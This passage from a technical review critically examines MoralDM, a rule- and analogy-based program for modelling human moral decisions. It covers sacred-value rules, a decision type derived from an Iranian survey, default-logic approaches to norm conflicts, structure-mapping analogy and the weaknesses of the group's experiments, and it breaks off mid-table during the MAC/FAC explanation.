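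The direction matters for dilemmas such as the bomb in the restaurant. A program built from either paper's prose would give the nine guests less weight when someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, and more weight when someone could throw a guest onto the bomb. The Göttingen students judged the opposite way. Since the printed code treats victims correctly, the error may be only in the papers' prose.

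For the starvation dilemma, all three texts classify both options as acting on the agent of harm and causing harm indirectly. They conclude that the options have the same structure, so the sacred value alone determines k. The classification is strained, because the famine threatens the refugees and the convoy is carrying the food that would save them. The conclusion doesn't follow either, since options with the same structure could still change k. In the dissertation's procedure, the two adjustments happen to cancel because one lowers k and the other raises it. In *Order of Magnitude Reasoning*, both make the program less sensitive, so k should have risen even without a sacred value.

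## Adding a rule or a new type of decision

A programmer can change how MoralDM decides by editing its knowledge base, without changing the formulas for k. The smallest change is adding a fact. Adding a rule is a larger change, and adding a new type of decision is larger still because it needs several rules and facts that work together. The larger the change, the more existing rules the programmer has to recheck.

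### New facts and new rules

Dehghani illustrates adding a fact with the Menominee, a Native American people for whom nature is sacred. European Americans in the same region don't value nature in the same way. A programmer adds nature to the list of sacred values to model the Menominee and leaves it out to model their neighbours.

One such fact can overturn a decision, because the utilitarian rule contains a negative condition:

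```
(<== (utilitarianChoice ?choice)
     (choicesAre ?choice)
     (uninferredSentence (involvesSacredValue ?choice))
     (highestUtilChoice ?choice))
```

The condition `uninferredSentence` holds when the program cannot derive the statement inside it. Suppose that felling one forest would save a larger one. If the list of sacred values doesn't mention forests, the program cannot derive that felling one involves a sacred value, so the utilitarian rule selects felling the smaller forest. Once the programmer adds forests to the list, the program can derive that statement and the utilitarian rule no longer applies. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which cannot happen in classical logic.

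A fact has no effect, however, unless a rule can use it. Entries in the list put the thing before the event, as in `(sacredValue Person Dying)`. Three of the five tests for sacred values in the dissertation's appendix put the event first, so as printed they would never find an entry. The terms must also match. The list pairs `FactoryWorker` with `EmployeeLayoff`, but the encoding of the jobs dilemma describes each worker as an `Employee` who is an `UnemployedPerson`. MoralDM still recognised a sacred value in that dilemma, so an unprinted rule or edit probably connected the two descriptions.

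If no existing rule makes the connection, the programmer has to write one. Such a rule gives the program another way to establish something, such as whether an option involves a sacred value, without changing the decision types. Dehghani wrote such rules for dilemmas in which the program had to tell whether an option benefits the person who chooses it or somebody else. One rule classifies an option as self-serving if it lets the person keep a reputation.

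### A decision type from an Iranian survey

Dehghani's best-documented change is a new type of decision. He gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people in Iran (143 men and 127 women), who were either students at the University of Tehran or in their last year of high school, preparing for college. Besides the starvation and jobs dilemmas, they read one about saving some species of fish by letting others go extinct, and one about trading an old-growth forest for a similar but larger one. Dehghani used Ritov and Baron's method to identify who held the value in each dilemma sacred, then looked at their choices.

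| Dilemma | Participants who held the value sacred | Majority choice among them |
|---|---|---|
| Starvation | 67% | Act (79%) |
| Fish | 42% | Act (81%) |
| Forest | 29% | Do nothing (89%) |
| Factory jobs | 23% | Do nothing (85%) |

The forest and jobs results agree with Ritov and Baron's finding that people with a sacred value prefer not to act, but the starvation and fish results show the opposite. When Dehghani asked for reasons, many participants with sacred values answered that one may sacrifice fewer lives to save more.

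He named this type of reasoning sacrificial-deontological and linked it to the prominence of sacrifice in Iranian culture. On his account, these participants held life sacred and gave up some lives to preserve more. He does not class this as utilitarian because, in his view, people who reason by costs and benefits hold nothing in the dilemma sacred and choose the option with the better total.

The survey only weakly supports a separate type of decision. A utilitarian could give the same reason, and the dissertation doesn't report how many people gave it. Some participants may also have called life sacred in the questionnaire even though they would trade it for a good enough outcome, which would explain the starvation result without a new kind of reasoning. It is also unclear why people who would sacrifice fish to save more fish refused to give up a forest for a larger one.

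### What the new rules check

The dissertation prints the rules for the new type, in the same notation as before:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(<== (sacrificialDeontologicalChoice ?choice)` | The sacrificial rule selects an option if |
| `(choices ?decision ?choice)` | the option belongs to this dilemma, |
| `(involvesSacredValue ?choice)` | it involves a sacred value, |
| `(involvesSacrifice ?choice ?agent)` | it sacrifices things of some kind |
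| `(consideredMoralAct Sacrifice ?agent))` | and the knowledge base lists sacrificing that kind of thing as moral. |
| `(<== (involvesSacrifice ?choice ?groupEffected)` | An option sacrifices things of some kind if |
| `(choicesAndConsequences ?choice ?consequence)` | it has a consequence, |
| `(highestUtilChoice ?choice)` | it has the higher utility |
| `(typeOfGroupEffected ?consequence ?groupEffected))` | and the consequence affects a group of that kind. |
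| `(consideredMoralAct Sacrifice Person)` | Sacrificing people is moral. |

In the starvation dilemma, rerouting the convoy leads to deaths, has the better total and affects people. The last line allows sacrificing people, so the rule selects rerouting.

That last line is also the only one that represents culture. It is supposed to record whether the modeled culture regards the sacrifice as moral, but it doesn't name a culture. To switch from Iranian to American participants, a programmer would have to delete the line, and then the sacrificial rule could never apply.

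The rules define sacrifice very broadly because they don't compare the kind of thing an option destroys with the kind it saves. MoralDM's totals are unweighted, so an option that killed one person and saved ten jobs would meet every condition. The Iranian participants had defended something much narrower, the loss of some lives to save more lives. The rules also require no minimum margin, so they would permit sacrificing 999 people to save 1,000, and nobody asked the participants about a margin that small.

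With the new type in place, MoralDM's decisions matched those of the Iranian participants in all four dilemmas. But Dehghani wrote the rules after seeing the participants' answers, so this match shows only that his notation can express those answers. To test whether the type predicts anything, he would have needed dilemmas he hadn't used to write it, perhaps with narrower margins or different things at stake.

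It is also unclear whose answers the program matched. In three of the dilemmas, most participants held nothing sacred, and Dehghani assumes that this majority reasoned by costs and benefits. If the target was the majority of all participants, the expected answer was therefore always to act, and a program that always chose the option with the better total would have scored four out of four without the new type. Only the starvation figures establish what most of the sample did, since 79% of 67% is already 53% of the sample. If the target was instead the people with sacred values, MoralDM needs the new type to separate the starvation and fish dilemmas from the other two. But it would also need the fact that sacrificing fish is moral, and the dissertation prints such a fact only for people.

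### What a new rule can break

Dehghani describes adding and removing decision types as straightforward for anyone who knows formal logic. The new rules are short, but the difficulty is in how they interact with the old ones.

In the starvation dilemma, the pure deontological rule still applies. Doing nothing involves a sacred value and, on the published account, the utilities count as close. Since MoralDM's rules are unranked, the printed ones would select both options: leave the convoy and reroute it. In his description, the program looks for a permissible sacrifice and returns it if it finds one, so the working version presumably gave the new rule precedence somehow. The printed rules contain nothing that does this. One repair is to add a condition to the older rule:

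```
(uninferredSentence (sacrificialDeontologicalChoice ?other))
```

The program would then do nothing only if the sacrificial rule selected no option. This works, but the programmer must edit an old rule to add a new one, and a fifth or sixth decision type could require edits to all the earlier rules.

Solved cases can also go out of date. If MoralDM solved the starvation dilemma before Dehghani added the sacrificial type, its case library still contains the decision to leave the convoy, and the analogical module can apply that decision to other dilemmas. Because MoralDM prefers its rules when the two modules disagree, the old case has most influence where the rules give no answer. The programmer would have to find the affected cases and solve them again. This is easier because MoralDM stores the reasons for each decision, including the decision type it used.

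### Default rules with exceptions

Some logics are designed so that programmers can make such changes without rewriting old rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that ethical rules are default rules, which hold in general but tolerate exceptions. They recommend answer set programming, in which the programmer writes rules and a solver computes answer sets. Each answer set is a collection of statements that fits all the rules and represents one possible solution. A program can have one or more answer sets, or none.

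The standard illustration, which Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) use in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, is that birds normally fly, unless they are penguins. The problem of the drunk owner who wants his ladder back has the same form:

```
must_return(X, T, Y) :- borrowed(X, T, Y), asked_back(Y, T),
                        not exception(X, T, Y).
exception(X, T, Y)   :- borrowed(X, T, Y), drunk(Y), dangerous(T).
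```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `not` means that the program cannot derive what follows. Ana has to return the ladder unless the program can derive an exception. If someone adds the facts that Ben is drunk and that ladders are dangerous, the program no longer concludes that she has to return it. To cover another kind of exception, the programmer adds another `exception` rule without changing the rule about returning things.

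Answer set programming also has a stronger negation, written with a minus sign. As Gupta and colleagues explain, `not drunk(ben)` holds if there is no evidence that Ben is drunk, while `-drunk(ben)` holds only if there is proof that he isn't. When information will often be missing, a programmer has to choose between them. With `not`, Ana returns the ladder unless she has heard that Ben is drunk, whereas with the minus sign she keeps it until she knows that he is sober.

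The same technique prevents the clash in the starvation dilemma:

```
stay      :- sacred_value, not exception.
exception :- saves_more, sacrifice_is_moral.
reroute   :- saves_more, sacrifice_is_moral.
```

Given only the facts `sacred_value` and `saves_more`, the program concludes that the convoy should stay on its route. If the programmer adds `sacrifice_is_moral`, the program instead concludes that the convoy should change course, and it never returns both conclusions.

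This works only if the programmer has noticed the conflict and decided which rule should give way. Otherwise, the result depends on how the program represents norms. Gupta and colleagues write an obligation as a constraint, which discards every answer set that violates it. Suppose one constraint rules out deaths in the first camp, another rules out deaths in the second, and the convoy can reach only one camp. No answer set satisfies both constraints, so the program has no solution. This alerts the programmer to the conflict but doesn't help anyone decide where to send the food.

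The same gap can open between whole ethical theories. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, criticise an earlier answer set framework that can judge an action under several theories but only one at a time, so it gives no final verdict when the theories disagree. (Their own system learns rules from examples, an approach covered in a later section.)

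A programmer could also rank the rules. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) uses a formalism by John Horty in which a theory consists of facts, default rules and a priority order among the rules. The programmer could rank the sacrificial rule above the rule for inaction when modeling Iranian participants and reverse the order for Ritov and Baron's. If the two rules are unranked, the theory supports two sets of conclusions, one for each choice. Under a strict reading, something is obligatory only if it appears in every set, so there is no obligation either way. Under a looser reading, appearing in one set is enough, so the person has an obligation to do both.

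### Norms that people change as they go

People also revise their norms by adding exceptions or changing their minds. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) works out how a program should handle these revisions. "Defeasible" means that later information can overturn a conclusion, and "deontic" means that the logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition.

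In the calculus, a norm states that a person regards some behavior in some context as obligatory, optional or impermissible. The calculus records what the person said and when, separately from what the program infers they believe. The program makes these inferences by inheritance. A prohibition passes down to more specific behavior, so if your sister forbids you to cook, she also forbids you to cook vegetables. An obligation passes up to more general behavior, so if you must wear a helmet on a bike, you must wear head protection. An obligation doesn't pass down, because someone who has to cook can choose what to cook.

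Each inference rule also lists the later statements that defeat it. These examples from the paper show how the calculus resolves some conflicts:

| What your sister says | What holds on Monday morning |
|---|---|
| You can't cook vegetables on Monday. *Later:* You must help cook vegetables in the morning. | You must help with the vegetables. Cooking peppers on your own is still forbidden. |
| You must help cook vegetables on Monday. *Later:* You can't cook vegetables in the morning. | You must not help with the vegetables. |
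| You must cook on Monday, and you can't cook vegetables in the morning (in either order). | You must cook, but not vegetables. |

In the first example, the new obligation makes an exception to a broader prohibition. In the second, the broader prohibition comes later and cancels the obligation altogether.

Programs that resolve conflicts between norms commonly prefer the most recent norm, the most specific one or the one with the highest authority. The third example supports Olson and colleagues' argument that preferring the most specific norm is unnecessary as a separate principle. They find no real conflict in the cases where it seems to be needed, since a duty to cook, for instance, does not imply a duty to cook vegetables.

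This argument depends on accepting inheritance, and passing obligations upward has a well-known difficulty. Posting a letter entails posting it or burning it, so a duty to post the letter would imply a duty to post it or burn it. The calculus avoids this example by allowing only simple behaviors, with no "or" in them. The paper's proofs establish what follows from the rules, but the researchers used their own judgment to decide the right resolution of each conflict. They did not ask people how they would interpret the sister's instructions.

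In later work, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, wrote a related set of rules in the notation that MoralDM uses, including `uninferredSentence`. They built the rules into SocialBot, a dialogue program that has to respect people's privacy. Their example is a woman named Karli, who gives instructions about her medical records. SocialBot may share something if Karli has stated a permission that covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition can do so in two ways:

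- It comes later and covers everything that the permission covers. If Karli says that her children must learn about her health conditions and later forbids sharing her medical records at all, SocialBot may no longer tell the children.
- It covers the planned action but only part of what the permission covers. If Karli allows sharing her records but forbids telling her husband about her prescriptions, SocialBot may share everything else. The order of the two statements makes no difference here.

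The programmer also has to decide how the program should treat acts that Karli has said nothing about. Olson and colleagues suggest that it should treat sensitive acts, such as sharing medical information, as forbidden until someone permits them, and ordinary acts, such as walking, as permitted until someone forbids them. In this system, norms only limit what the program may do. Even if Karli says that SocialBot must tell her children something, it is only permitted to tell them, not required to. Such rules could exclude one of the options in the starvation dilemma, but if both were permissible, they would give no reason to prefer either.

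It is also unclear what "later" would mean if the method were applied to the two decision types. Suppose a person first forbids any action that causes refugees to die, then permits such actions when they save more people. The calculus treats the permission as an exception and allows rerouting. If the person makes the same two statements in the opposite order, the prohibition cancels the permission and the convoy has to stay. This is reasonable for one person's instructions, since people change their minds. But the Iranian participants held the rule against killing and the rule about sacrifice at the same time, so a time stamp would record only when a programmer typed in each rule.

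The calculus also handles only one person's or institution's norms at a time and takes every statement at face value. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson goes on to consider ambiguous statements, unreliable speakers, and when a program can safely adopt someone else's norms.

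## Carrying a decision over from a solved case

When none of MoralDM's rules covers a dilemma, its analogical module looks for solved cases with a similar structure and copies their decision. The module finds matches with the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which is a general program for finding analogies and contains nothing about morality. Researchers have also used SME to solve physics problems and compare sketches.

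### Matching by relations

SME implements structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. As *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) summarizes it, an analogy conveys that a system of relations among the objects in one situation, the base, also holds among the objects in another, the target. The objects themselves can be very different. The burned bicycle and Ana's ladder don't look much alike, but both were on loan when an accident destroyed them.

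Gentner held that the mapping depends only on "syntactic properties of the knowledge representation" (quoted in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), not on what the statements are about. SME can therefore match a lost job to a lost life if both have the same place in their descriptions, because it cannot detect that one is worse.

Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026), in *SMTB*, introduce a competing program and list the four constraints that the theory puts on a mapping:

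- Each item in the base corresponds to at most one item in the target, and the reverse.
- If two statements correspond, the things they are about must correspond as well.
- Statements with the same relation are better matches than statements with different relations.
- Large systems of linked relations are better than isolated likenesses, especially if they include higher-order relations, which are statements about other statements, such as that one event caused another.

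The standard example compares water with heat. In the base, a pipe joins a beaker to a vial, and water flows through it because the pressure is higher in the beaker. In the target, a bar connects hot coffee to an ice cube and carries heat between them. The coffee is warmer than the ice, but the target description doesn't include the reason the heat flows. A good mapping pairs the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, the water with the heat and the pipe with the bar. A program that looked for shared properties would instead pair the water with the coffee because both are liquids.

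SME finds the better mapping in five steps:

1. It lists all plausible local matches between statements, including ones that contradict each other. The beaker is also wider than the vial, so "greater" in the target could match either the difference in pressure or the difference in width.
2. It builds small consistent combinations, called kernels. It starts from a match between two statements that are not part of larger ones and adds everything that match requires. Matching the two flows, for instance, requires all four pairs of objects in the good mapping.
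3. It scores the matches. Each one starts with a score and passes some of it down to the matches between its parts, so an object gains from belonging to a deep structure.
4. It merges kernels, starting with the highest-scoring one and repeatedly adding the best remaining one that fits. It also tries a few other starting points and returns up to three mappings.
5. It draws candidate inferences. The base states that the difference in pressure causes the flow, and the target has no such statement. Since the parts of the statement do have counterparts, SME fills the gap and suggests that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow.

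Some made-up scores show how the third step favours linked relations. Suppose each match between statements starts at 1 and passes its full score down. The match between the two "greater" statements raises the match between pressure and temperature to 2. The beaker and coffee pair receives those 2 points plus 1 from the match between the flows, for a total of 3. The water and coffee pair receives only 1, because both are liquids.

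The fourth step merges kernels greedily. SME never removes a kernel it has added, so it can miss the best overall mapping. The fifth step has a more serious weakness. *Neural Analogical Matching* (2020) gives SME's default criterion, which admits an unmatched base statement as a candidate inference if something the statement depends on has a counterpart. Taken literally, this also admits the inference that heat is a liquid with a flat top, because the base contains those facts about water. SME doesn't check whether its inferences are true. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2016) describes a robot that uses SME to find actions suited to its situation. It therefore adds a separate step to test each inference against the robot's knowledge.

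### From the factory to the refugee camps

Dehghani works through an analogy in which the base is the jobs dilemma, where you could move money from a plant with 50 workers to one with 500. MoralDM had already solved this dilemma and decided to leave the money where it was. It stored that decision and the reason for it, shown here with shortened identifiers:

```
(implies
  (and (involvesSacredValue inaction2)
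       (involvesSacredValue transfer2)
       (notOrdersOfMagnitudeDifferent choice2)
       (isInaction inaction2))
  (pureDeontologicalChoice inaction2))
(makeDecision inaction2)
```

The target is the starvation dilemma, which has no `makeDecision` statement yet. The two printed encodings support these correspondences:

| Factory case | Starvation dilemma | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Your choice | Your choice | Each has two options. |
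| Transferring the money | Ordering the convoy to the second camp | You do it, and it brings about a rescue. |
| Doing nothing | Doing nothing | It is the alternative to that action. |
| The rescue | The rescue | You carry it out, and it prevents a harm. |
| 500 workers | 1,000 people in the second camp | They benefit from the rescue. |
| 50 workers | 100 people in the first camp | The action harms them. |

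SME could have paired the options the wrong way round. The factory encoding uses the relation `causes-PropSit` to link the transfer to a rescue. The starvation encoding uses it twice, to link the order to a rescue and inaction to the deaths of the 1,000 people. Based on that relation alone, the transfer could match either option. If it matched inaction, the factory's inaction would have to match the order, and the program would select sending the convoy to the second camp.

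The linked relations prevent this. In both dilemmas the rescue has beneficiaries, "you" perform it by means of the action, and it prevents something. A death has none of these relations, so the wrong pairing gets much less support. With the options paired correctly, SME replaces `inaction2` with `inaction1` in the stored decision and produces the candidate inference `(makeDecision inaction1)`, the decision to leave the convoy on its route.

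The mapping pairs the numbers without comparing them. It matches 500 with 1,000 and 50 with 100, and it would also match 500 with 101. SME may also project facts that make no sense in the target, such as that the refugees are unemployed. These facts do no harm here because MoralDM uses only the inference about which option to choose.

The factory case has a similarity of 0.474 to the target. MoralDM adjusts SME's raw score for the size of the dilemma, since long descriptions offer more to match. Blass and Forbus's later version divides the raw score by the score the target gets when SME matches it with itself. On that scale, an identical case scores 1.

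Some of the missing half may be morally important. Weitekamp and MacLellan criticise SME for requiring nested statements to correspond all the way down. In their example, SME matches the left sides of 4x + 1 = 3² and 4x + 1 = 9. But the second equation has nothing to match the separate 3 and 2 in the first, so SME can't match the equations as wholes and doesn't identify the right sides as the only difference.

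The encodings of the two dilemmas both state that acting harms the smaller group, and both describe that harm as a bundle of statements. The bundle has four parts in the factory case and seven in the starvation dilemma, partly because the latter describes the camp and the event of dying. According to Weitekamp and MacLellan, SME only matches expressions with the same number of parts. If that applied to these bundles, the mapping would omit the fact that acting hurts anyone, and the two smaller groups would correspond only through isolated facts such as having a size. (MoralDM's version of SME may have been more flexible.) The decision would still carry over, because it only requires inaction to match inaction. The system could then use the same analogy to recommend leaving the convoy on its route even if rerouting it harmed nobody, unless a later test rejected the analogy.

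### Which analogies count

MoralDM compares a new dilemma with every solved case, so it needs some way to reject poor matches. Dehghani describes three acceptance tests:

- The similarity between the two cases must be above 0.45.
- The two cases must have the same utility relation, meaning that the totals for their options count as close in both or as distant in both. Otherwise they probably call for different types of decision.
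- If the intention behind the stored decision has moral value, the intention behind the new one must have it too.

The factory case passes all three tests. Its similarity is just high enough, MoralDM classifies the utilities in both dilemmas as close, and Dehghani finds no difference in intention.

The utility test probably excluded very little. All the test dilemmas involve sacred values, which almost always make the utilities close if MoralDM used the repaired version of its arithmetic. Two such cases would then pass the test no matter how different their numbers were.

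The intention test appears only in the dissertation, and it has nothing to check in the factory analogy because neither encoding contains a statement about intentions. The printed rules for the test mostly concern people who risk or sacrifice their lives or help someone else. Dehghani needed these rules for Iranian stories in which the same act can be admirable or selfish depending on its motive, which the section on cultural stories covers.

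The similarity test also has a problem, because its threshold was chosen using dilemmas from the test set. Dehghani picked four of them at random and ran the analogical module on them with thresholds from 0.35 to 0.6, in steps of 0.05. The module did best at 0.45, so he used that value in all the experiments. The factory analogy would have failed at 0.5. The Northwestern group's experiments used only sixteen different dilemmas, so a quarter of them helped to set the threshold and then counted towards the score. With only six values to choose from, this can't have inflated the results much, but the experiments were not a fully independent test.

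MoralDM counts how many of the accepted analogs support each option in the new dilemma and chooses the option with the most support. If there is a tie, it chooses the option whose supporting analogs have the higher average similarity to the new dilemma. A close match therefore counts no more than a marginal one unless there is a tie. For example, if two solved cases with a similarity of 0.46 support leaving the convoy and a third, almost identical to the new dilemma at 0.9, supports rerouting it, MoralDM chooses to leave the convoy. This method also favours whatever decision is most common in the case library.

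MoralDM then compares the result of the vote with the decision from the rules. In both 2008 papers, Dehghani and colleagues have the program follow the rules when the two modules disagree. Dehghani later adds an exception: if the new dilemma closely resembles its nearest analog, MoralDM follows the analog instead. He doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be. The exception makes the program more like a person who trusts a vivid precedent over a general principle, but it also removes a safeguard, since a dilemma can resemble a solved case in almost every respect and still differ in the one that matters, as with the two versions of the restaurant bomb.

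### Three experiments

The Northwestern group again counted a decision as correct when it matched the majority's answer, and it recorded how each module did alone:

| Experiment | Dilemmas | Rules correct | Analogy correct | MoralDM correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Second | 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

The first experiment used four dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich and four from Ritov and Baron. MoralDM solved them one after another and added each correct decision to its case library. The analogical module failed on the first dilemma because the library was empty. It also failed on two others, and Dehghani and colleagues attribute those failures to the dilemmas' different causal structure.

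One of the two was the torpedo dilemma, in which the action destroys the threat. In the starvation dilemma, the action redirects a convoy of food. Dehghani reports that this difference led to invalid mappings and incorrect decisions. The rules gave the right answer in all three cases, so MoralDM as a whole did too.

The second experiment used all twelve dilemmas from Ritov and Baron and was meant to show that analogy can help where the rules have gaps. The rules failed on four dilemmas, and the analogical module solved three of them. One was about Israeli settlements, where the rules had not classified the land as sacred. The analogical module solved it using similar cases, including one in which a nature preserve was the sacred value. Neither module solved the fourth dilemma. Dehghani and colleagues write in the companion paper that such dilemmas would need special rules. They consider it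 implausible that people reason with such rules, which gave them another reason to prefer analogy.

The published descriptions don't explain why MoralDM accepted the settlement analogy. According to the printed rules, if MoralDM can't find a sacred value, it treats the dilemma as utilitarian and picks the option with the better total utility. That answer would have been wrong, and it would have overruled the analogy. The utilities would also have counted as distant, unlike those in the nature-preserve case, so the utility test should have rejected the match. Instead, both papers report that the rules gave no answer. Perhaps the program could not calculate the utilities, or perhaps the analogy supplied the missing sacred value. Dehghani and colleagues say the analogical module also helps determine whether a new dilemma contains a sacred value, but they don't describe how.

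The source of the solved cases is also unclear. Dehghani writes that the analogical module always fails on the first dilemma of an experiment because the library starts empty. This can't be true of the second experiment, where the module failed on only one dilemma and the rules failed on it too. If that dilemma had come first, MoralDM would have had no decision to store, and the module would have failed again on the next one.

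The companion paper gives a procedure that fits the result. For each dilemma, Dehghani and colleagues gave the program a library of the other eleven, already solved. But there was one dilemma that neither module could solve, so its stored decision must have come from the researchers. The experiment therefore shows what analogy can do when all the other cases have been solved, but not whether a program can build up its own library from a few rules.

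Dehghani concludes from the two experiments that MoralDM needs both modules. Within each experiment, however, the combination did no better than one module alone. The rules would have scored eight out of eight in the first, and analogy eleven out of twelve in the second. The case for combining them depends on taking both experiments together, since neither module was better in both. It also depends on how meaningful the scores are, because the rules did well on dilemmas that their list of sacred values closely follows, and analogy did well on a set with a peculiarity described below.

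### What happens as the library grows

The third experiment tested whether the analogical module improves with experience. The group took the eight solved dilemmas from the first experiment and formed every library of one to seven cases, 254 in all. With each library, the module tried to decide every dilemma that the library didn't contain. For example, the eight single-case libraries gave 56 decisions in total, and the eight seven-case libraries gave one decision each.

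As the library grew, the share of correct decisions rose steadily (r = 0.97) and the share of dilemmas without an answer fell (r = −0.95). Wrong decisions rose from 18% to 25%, an increase that Dehghani and colleagues report as not significant (r = 0.53, p < 0.22). Dehghani takes the results as support for the broader claim that people rely more on recognising familiar situations as they gain experience in a domain.

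The fall in unanswered dilemmas was bound to happen. Whether a solved case passes the acceptance tests doesn't depend on what else is in the library, so adding a case can create new analogs but never removes old ones. The accuracy of the new answers is more informative, and most of them were right. Blass and Forbus give the module's best accuracy in this experiment as 75%. Together with the 25% of wrong decisions, this implies that with seven cases the module answered all eight dilemmas and got two wrong. It also made two incorrect decisions in the first experiment, so these may well have been the same dilemmas. If so, adding cases didn't help with them.

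The statistical test is weak evidence about the rise in errors. The researchers calculated each correlation from seven points, one for each library size. With so few points, a correlation has to be above about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so even a fairly steady increase could fail the test. The points are also not independent, because they all use the same eight dilemmas. The result is compatible with either no real increase in errors or a substantial one.

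An increase in wrong answers would matter because a wrong answer can be worse than none. When the analogical module has no answer, the rules or a person can still decide. A wrong answer does little damage if the rules cover the dilemma and overrule it, as happened in the first experiment. But people would mainly use analogy for dilemmas that the rules don't cover, where nothing would overrule a wrong answer and MoralDM could store and reuse it. In the first experiment, the researchers added only correct decisions to the library, which they could do because they knew how the participants had answered.

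### The "do nothing" problem

Blass and Forbus later pointed out that the right answer to most of these dilemmas was "do nothing", so a program could do well on them by chance. When they tested an extended MoralDM in 2015, they left those dilemmas out and used eight from Waldmann and Dieterich.

This appears to apply to all twelve dilemmas in the second experiment, since they came from Ritov and Baron and so were among those left out. If it does, a program that always chose to do nothing would have scored twelve out of twelve, compared with MoralDM's eleven.

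The group's own significance test obscures this. Dehghani reports p < 0.01 for the second experiment, which fits a comparison with tossing a coin, since a coin gets at least eleven out of twelve right about three times in a thousand. That comparison would make sense if half the dilemmas called for action, but none of them does, so the program should be compared with one that always gives the same answer.

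The problem affects the analogical module more than the rules. Every case in its library apparently had inaction as the stored decision, so every analog supported the right answer as long as SME matched the inaction options in the two cases. That was easy because the encodings label the option of doing nothing as `Inaction`. Which case the module found most similar therefore made no difference to the decision. The nature preserve is a sensible precedent for the settlement dilemma, since both involve land that people refuse to trade, but the road-safety program and the factory would have led to the same decision. The group's other worked examples have the same limitation. One paper solves the starvation dilemma by analogy to the road-safety dilemma, the other does the reverse, and both copy a decision to do nothing.

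Analogy widened MoralDM's coverage by producing answers to three dilemmas for which the rules had none. But the experiment doesn't show that the analogy module got them right by finding relevant cases. A single extra rule, to do nothing when no other rule applies, would have solved the same three dilemmas and the one that MoralDM missed.

The group could fairly reply that it was modeling people, who do prefer inaction in these dilemmas, so a model of omission bias should often choose to do nothing. But this supports any model with a preference for inaction, whether or not it uses analogy. Analogy also carries over a reason that a user can inspect and question, which the fixed rule would not, but the experiments didn't measure the quality of the explanations.

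Dilemmas with different answers would give a better test, and Dehghani and colleagues had a few. In another experiment in the companion paper, they used the four dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich and had the program choose between acting on the threat and acting on the victim. Both options were actions, so SME couldn't match them by the label `Inaction` and had to rely on their causal structure. The analogical module was tested on each dilemma with the other three as its library, and it chose correctly in three of the four. This is somewhat better evidence that structure mapping can carry over a moral distinction, but there were only four dilemmas, and the right answer was always to act on the threat.

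The 254 libraries also mixed dilemmas from the two sources, which makes the third experiment harder to interpret. Blass and Forbus treat its eight dilemmas as the ones they used themselves, all from Waldmann and Dieterich, but according to the earlier papers and the dissertation, the experiment reused the mixed set from the first. If the earlier accounts are right, a program that always did nothing would have scored at least four out of eight, compared with six for the analogical module at its best. The program's score on the other four depends on which versions the researchers used and which answers they counted as correct, and the accounts differ on both.

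Blass and Forbus's own eight dilemmas form four pairs, such as the two versions of the restaurant bomb. Acting is right in one version and wrong in the other, so a system that always gives the same answer gets only half of the dilemmas right. The pairing also makes it harder to find a suitable precedent, because the solved case that looks most like a new dilemma often has the opposite decision.

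## Finding the right case among many similar ones

The 2008 version of MoralDM compared each new dilemma with every solved case in its library. This is quick with eleven cases, but a program meant to draw on as much experience as a person has could not run a full structural match against every case. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) estimate in *MAC/FAC* that the time needed for the first step of a match grows with the square of the number of items in the descriptions, so doubling the detail makes that step take about four times as long.

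A fast search can still find the wrong case, because the solved dilemma that looks most like a new one may call for the opposite decision. In both versions of the restaurant dilemma, a bomb threatens nine guests, and saving them means that one person dies. Participants leaned towards throwing the bomb onto the patio but against throwing a guest onto the bomb. A program that has solved only one version will treat it as a close match for the other and copy the wrong decision.

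### The principle of double effect

Blass and Forbus explain the difference with double effect, the principle that allows harm as a side effect but not as a means. One way to apply it is to imagine the victim absent. If the patio were empty, throwing the bomb there would save the nine just as well, so the death on the patio is a side effect. The other plan can't work without a guest to throw, so that guest's death is the means.

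Waldmann and Dieterich tested whether this distinction explains people's judgments. In their second experiment, they added a version of the train dilemma in which the side track loops back to the main track. The train would go round the loop and still hit the ten passengers if the bus with two passengers weren't there to stop it. The two are therefore a means of saving the ten, although the action is still to redirect the train. About forty students rated each version on the same six-point scale as before:

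| Action | Role of the two passengers | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the train to an ordinary side track | Side effect | 4.85 |
| Redirect the train to the looped track | Means | 4.74 |
| Push their bus in front of the train | Means | 3.73 |

The looped track scored almost the same as the ordinary side track, but if double effect explained the ratings, it should have scored about as low as pushing the bus. This suggests that people respond to whether the action targets the threat or the victim. In an earlier study by other psychologists, the looped track scored in between. Waldmann and Dieterich suspect the difference came from that study's wording, which described the victim as a heavy object that would slow the trolley down.

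Blass and Forbus acknowledge that later research has challenged double effect, but they keep it as the simplest account of the results they simulate. Using double effect makes no difference for their eight dilemmas, since every action that uses the victims as a means also targets them. But a program that followed double effect strictly would not redirect the train onto the looped track, although the students favoured redirecting it.

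### A quick count before the careful comparison

Blass and Forbus added MAC/FAC, a two-stage search program, to avoid matching every case in full. An earlier *MAC/FAC* paper explains that the name stands for "many are called but few are chosen".

The first stage ignores structure and only counts. For each case, the program stores a content vector, a list of how often each relation or concept occurs in the description. It compares two cases by multiplying their counts for each concept and adding up the results, which mathematicians call a dot product. These made-up counts show what happens when the new dilemma is about throwing the bomb:

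| Concept | New: throw the bomb onto a guest | Stored: throw a guest onto the bomb | Stored: redirect the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Restaurant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Throwing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Train | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Redirecting | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dying | 2 | 2 | 2 |
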